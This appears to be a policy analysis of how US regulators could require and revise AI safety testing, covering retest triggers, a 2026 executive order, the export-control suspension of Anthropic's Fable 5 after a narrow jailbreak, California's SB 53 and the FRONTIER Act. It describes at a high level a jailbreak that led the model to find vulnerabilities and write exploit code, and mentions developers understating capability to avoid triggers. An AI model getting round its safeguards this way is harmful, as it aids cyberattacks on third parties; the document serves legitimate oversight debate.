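A regulator could still use part of the idea by having the plan list the events after which old test results no longer count, rather than the changes a developer may make. Officials would then only have to recognise that a model may have changed enough to need another test, not predict what it will learn. Anderljung and colleagues wanted reassessment after significant new information, and the plan would define "significant" before the developer has a release date to meet. A law that requires new tests after a "substantial modification" needs a similar definition.

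The triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | Why the old results may not hold | What the developer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets a new tool, such as control of a web browser | It can now do things that it could only describe before | Tests of what it does with the tool, including whether it stays within authorised systems |
| The developer trains it further, using more than an agreed amount of computing power | Its abilities or its refusals may have changed | Quick automated tests for every listed hazard |
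| Its score on a quick test rises by 10 points | It may have become much more capable | The full evaluation for that hazard |
| The developer replaces or removes a safeguard | Harmful requests may now succeed | Red-teaming of the new safeguards |
| Someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities | The original test was too weak, even if the model is the same | The original test with the new method |

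Developers should measure the 10-point rise from the last fully evaluated version, for the same reason that claims of equivalence need a fixed reference. If they measured from the previous version instead, a series of 4-point rises would never reach the 10-point trigger.

Approving a plan for future changes would let developers release small updates quickly and save slow tests for the models that need them. The plan should also name the earlier version that customers would use during a new evaluation.

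Developers would have an incentive to keep scores just below the trigger, for instance by trying less hard to draw out the model's abilities. A regulator could discourage this by requiring developers to save every released version and testing a few at random. It could also borrow the FDA's rule that a maker generally needs permission to change the plan.

Quick tests cover only hazards that someone has already listed, so a model could gain an unexpected dangerous ability without its scores changing. The triggers for new tools and further training help a little, because they require testers to re-examine the model even if its scores are the same. A regulator could also make incidents a trigger. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, this would have required every developer with similar agents to test whether theirs stayed within authorised systems.

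## Who can set and change AI tests in the United States

No federal official in the United States clearly has the legal power to order a developer to retest a model. In 2026 the government instead set up a voluntary review with a secret benchmark, and it used export law when it wanted one model off the market. California leaves the design of tests largely to developers. A bill in Congress would give that job to licensed private organisations.

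### The June order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

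The agencies also had to design the voluntary 30-day review. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer and the government can jointly choose trusted partners to receive early access. Hospitals or banks, for example, can then use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House cancelled its signing in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Thirty days is long enough to run automated attacks on a practice network many times, and the order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities.

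The order sets up only part of a test requirement. It names a hazard, and officials have a measurement and a threshold that outsiders can't see. But the threshold only determines which models the government would like to examine early. The order doesn't identify a score at which a model is too dangerous to release, or penalize developers for a high score. A developer whose model scored extremely high on the benchmark could decline the review and release it anyway.

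Officials can replace a classified benchmark whenever models become too capable for it, without waiting for Congress, and developers can't train their models on its tasks. But as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out, officials may also be able to widen or narrow the review without telling or consulting the public. If the review covered half as many models next year, outsiders wouldn't know whether models had become less dangerous or officials had raised the threshold.

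### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, three days after the deadline, the White House discussed its framework for the review with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only companies that take part will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether they would include foreign governments.

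The order requires the benchmark to be secret, but not the framework. Without revealing the test tasks, officials could publish how long they may hold a model, who may see it and how a developer can dispute a result. As it is, a company outside the process can't prepare for the review. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

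Within days of the June order, CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter, he noted that CAISI had published findings of serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Businesses could use those findings to decide which models to avoid.

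### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cyber work. Fable 5, the public version, has *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block requests if they look like cyberattack attempts.

Before release, Anthropic had these safeguards tested by its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. They spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities.

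Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report and considered it a threat to national security.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events of Friday 12 June. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

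The controls banned access by foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The access restriction therefore took Fable off the market, although the government had never published a safety test that the model had to pass.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

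Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When it later tested this, three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also said that developers could release almost nothing if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak.

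Officials were unconvinced and maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous cyber abilities, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports his account and a further worry that China might copy the model by studying its answers. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

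The two sides used different standards for passing. Officials asked whether someone could get past the safeguards to obtain dangerous help, while Anthropic asked how much that help added to what attackers already had. Anthropic's comparison is the better measure of the extra danger, but Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back. IAPP reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

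Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls. He may be right, but without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

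### What changed before Fable returned

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Fable then passes these to an older model. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the researchers thought highly of the safeguards that officials had considered inadequate.

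The company also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The executive order, issued four weeks earlier, had stated that it created no requirement for approval.

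The correction took 18 days, while the FDA took 19 months to issue new diabetes guidance after the 2007 warning about rosiglitazone. But the FDA's guidance applied to every new diabetes drug, whereas Anthropic's new classifier protects only Fable. Other developers can't tell from the episode how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government acts, or what repair the government will accept. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

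Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
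- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. These measurements are sensible, but they would be used to judge models sold by the companies proposing them. A government could adopt the four questions and set its own limit on the scores.

### The case for acting quickly

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It objects that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but thinks the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, under rules and oversight from Congress. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, with no formal way to appeal. Cato fears that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike.

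The best defence of the government is that it could reverse a suspension but might not be able to reverse the harm from an attack. Suppose that suspending a model costs its developer and customers $100 million a day, and that attackers might use it to do $50 billion of damage. A day's suspension is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that damage by more than 0.2 percentage points. On 12 June, officials had a report from researchers at a major technology company, and they say the developer refused to act. Writing and publishing a standard first could have taken weeks, during which anyone who discovered the technique could have used it.

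This defence works only if the suspension lowers the risk. If eight other models can write the same attack, a hacker who loses access to Fable can use one of those. Officials could have checked within days whether other models can do this by giving them the same vulnerabilities. The argument therefore supports a short emergency stop much better than it supports 18 days of controls without a public technical explanation.

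In its statement on the day of the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

### California's reliance on developers

California's SB 53 gives officials a much smaller role. A Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Developers can therefore fix a fault in a test as soon as they find it, or weaken the test, without waiting for the legislature.

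How well the state can verify these claims depends partly on decisions it makes when implementing the law. The Carnegie report lists several, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. Detail matters because an inspector can check whether a company did the 300 hours of red-teaming it promised, whereas a promise of "appropriate testing" is so vague that it is almost impossible to break.

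The Carnegie report calls the law a first step and urges California to build up its capacity for evaluation. Some contributors have since joined organizations with an interest in the outcome: one works for Anthropic, another works for the state office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers works for OpenAI.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

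The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its safety practices are adequate. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these verifiers.

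Organisations applying for a verifier's licence, not Congress or the under secretary, would propose the benchmarks and methods and explain how they would keep them up to date. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to make the recommended repairs. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to replace a failing test, unlike the writers of ordinary benchmarks.

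The pass mark is much vaguer. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 expects $10 billion of harm and passes the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 expects $100 billion and fails it. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which verifier is right, so Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about AI approval apply here.

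Developers will prefer to hire a lenient verifier. European device makers also choose the notified bodies that check their products, and one of those bodies certified PIP's breast implants. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding sources. Having the under secretary assign a verifier to each developer would go further, because verifiers couldn't then attract customers by being lenient.

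The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over deaths and serious injuries that their wilful misconduct caused. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, perhaps only after a catastrophe.

The bill's scheme is closer to a continuing audit than to the FDA's approval of a drug. A developer could release a new model without waiting for a verifier's approval, but it would have to publish its own risk assessments by the time of release, and its verifier would report on its practices at least every six months. A developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for obstructing the verifier or ignoring its report. The bill sets no automatic penalty for a bad report, though the under secretary's regulations could require corrections in some circumstances.

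### When the bill would require another assessment

The bill does more than the June order or SB 53 to make someone look again after a model is released. Some of its reviews happen at fixed intervals, and others follow an event:

| Event | What follows | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Six months pass since the last report | The verifier reports again on the developer's practices | At least every 6 months |
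| A year passes | The under secretary reviews the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks | At least once a year |
| The verifier concludes that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid | It sends a supplementary report to the developer and the under secretary | 7 days |
| The developer learns of a critical safety incident | It reports to the under secretary | 72 hours |
| An incident or a substantial change to a model raises concern | The under secretary can order an extra assessment | At any time |
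| The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It refers the case to the commerce secretary | 72 hours |

The seven-day duty can apply even if the developer hasn't changed the model, for instance when users discover a new ability. The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore have been more likely to qualify under the bill than under California's definition.

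The under secretary would review the law's computing threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

The bill avoids one mistake in the EU's AI Act, which set a starting date for high-risk duties before the standards were ready. Developers would have to hire a verifier a year after the under secretary first licensed one that had the capacity to take a customer. But if no organisation could propose adequate methods, the duty would never begin.

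The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. It says the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations. The FRONTIER Act gets the sequence partly right by putting licensing before verification, but it provides no interim test for the years when nobody qualifies.

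### Emergency orders with reasons

The bill would also explicitly allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. As in SB 53, such a risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary would have to make a new finding to renew a final order.

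Under these rules, the letter about Fable would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic could have requested a quick hearing, where the government would have had to justify the order, and then gone to court. Officials could still have acted the same day if the danger was too urgent for advance notice. Most of what Cato found missing would therefore have taken the government little time to provide.

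It isn't clear that Fable would have met the threshold, or that Anthropic's main defence would have succeeded. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available". But the bill excludes public information only when it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A court might have to decide whether help from a rival company's chatbot counts as public.

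The bill would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as keeping a valuable technology away from China. Before making a finding, the secretary would also have to apply any testing methods the department had published. A secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any. Congress could prevent this by requiring the department to publish its methods and allowing it to keep only the test tasks secret.

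An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, and would normally extend to retrained versions of the model.

### Federal testing and state laws

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that the government run the tests itself. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The Department of Energy would run a programme that includes both standardised and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers couldn't choose a lenient examiner, but the department would need the kind of testing staff that CAISI has struggled to recruit.

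The other arrangements divide the work differently:

| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who runs it | What can lead to a change | Reach over released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies, in secret | The government, if the developer agrees | A decision by officials | No new power to withdraw them |
| Export controls, as used on Fable | No published test | Amazon found the fault; CAISI tested the repair | A report of a jailbreak | Can block foreign users, which led Anthropic to suspend everyone |
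| California's SB 53 | Developers | Developers, with verification by the state | A developer's own decision, or a new law | Reports of severe incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed verifiers, within federal rules | Licensed verifiers | Obsolete methods, new evidence or an incident | Extra assessments and emergency suspension |

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. According to its sponsors' summary, the targets are the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would then have one set of rules, and a small state office wouldn't have to judge the world's most advanced models on its own.

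But if the federal rules turned out to be too weak, states could no longer tighten them. Congress would also end early what the Carnegie report calls California's experiment. State attorneys general could still request developers' reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules, but they couldn't require a better test. Congress could instead let states add requirements until the first federal verifier is licensed.
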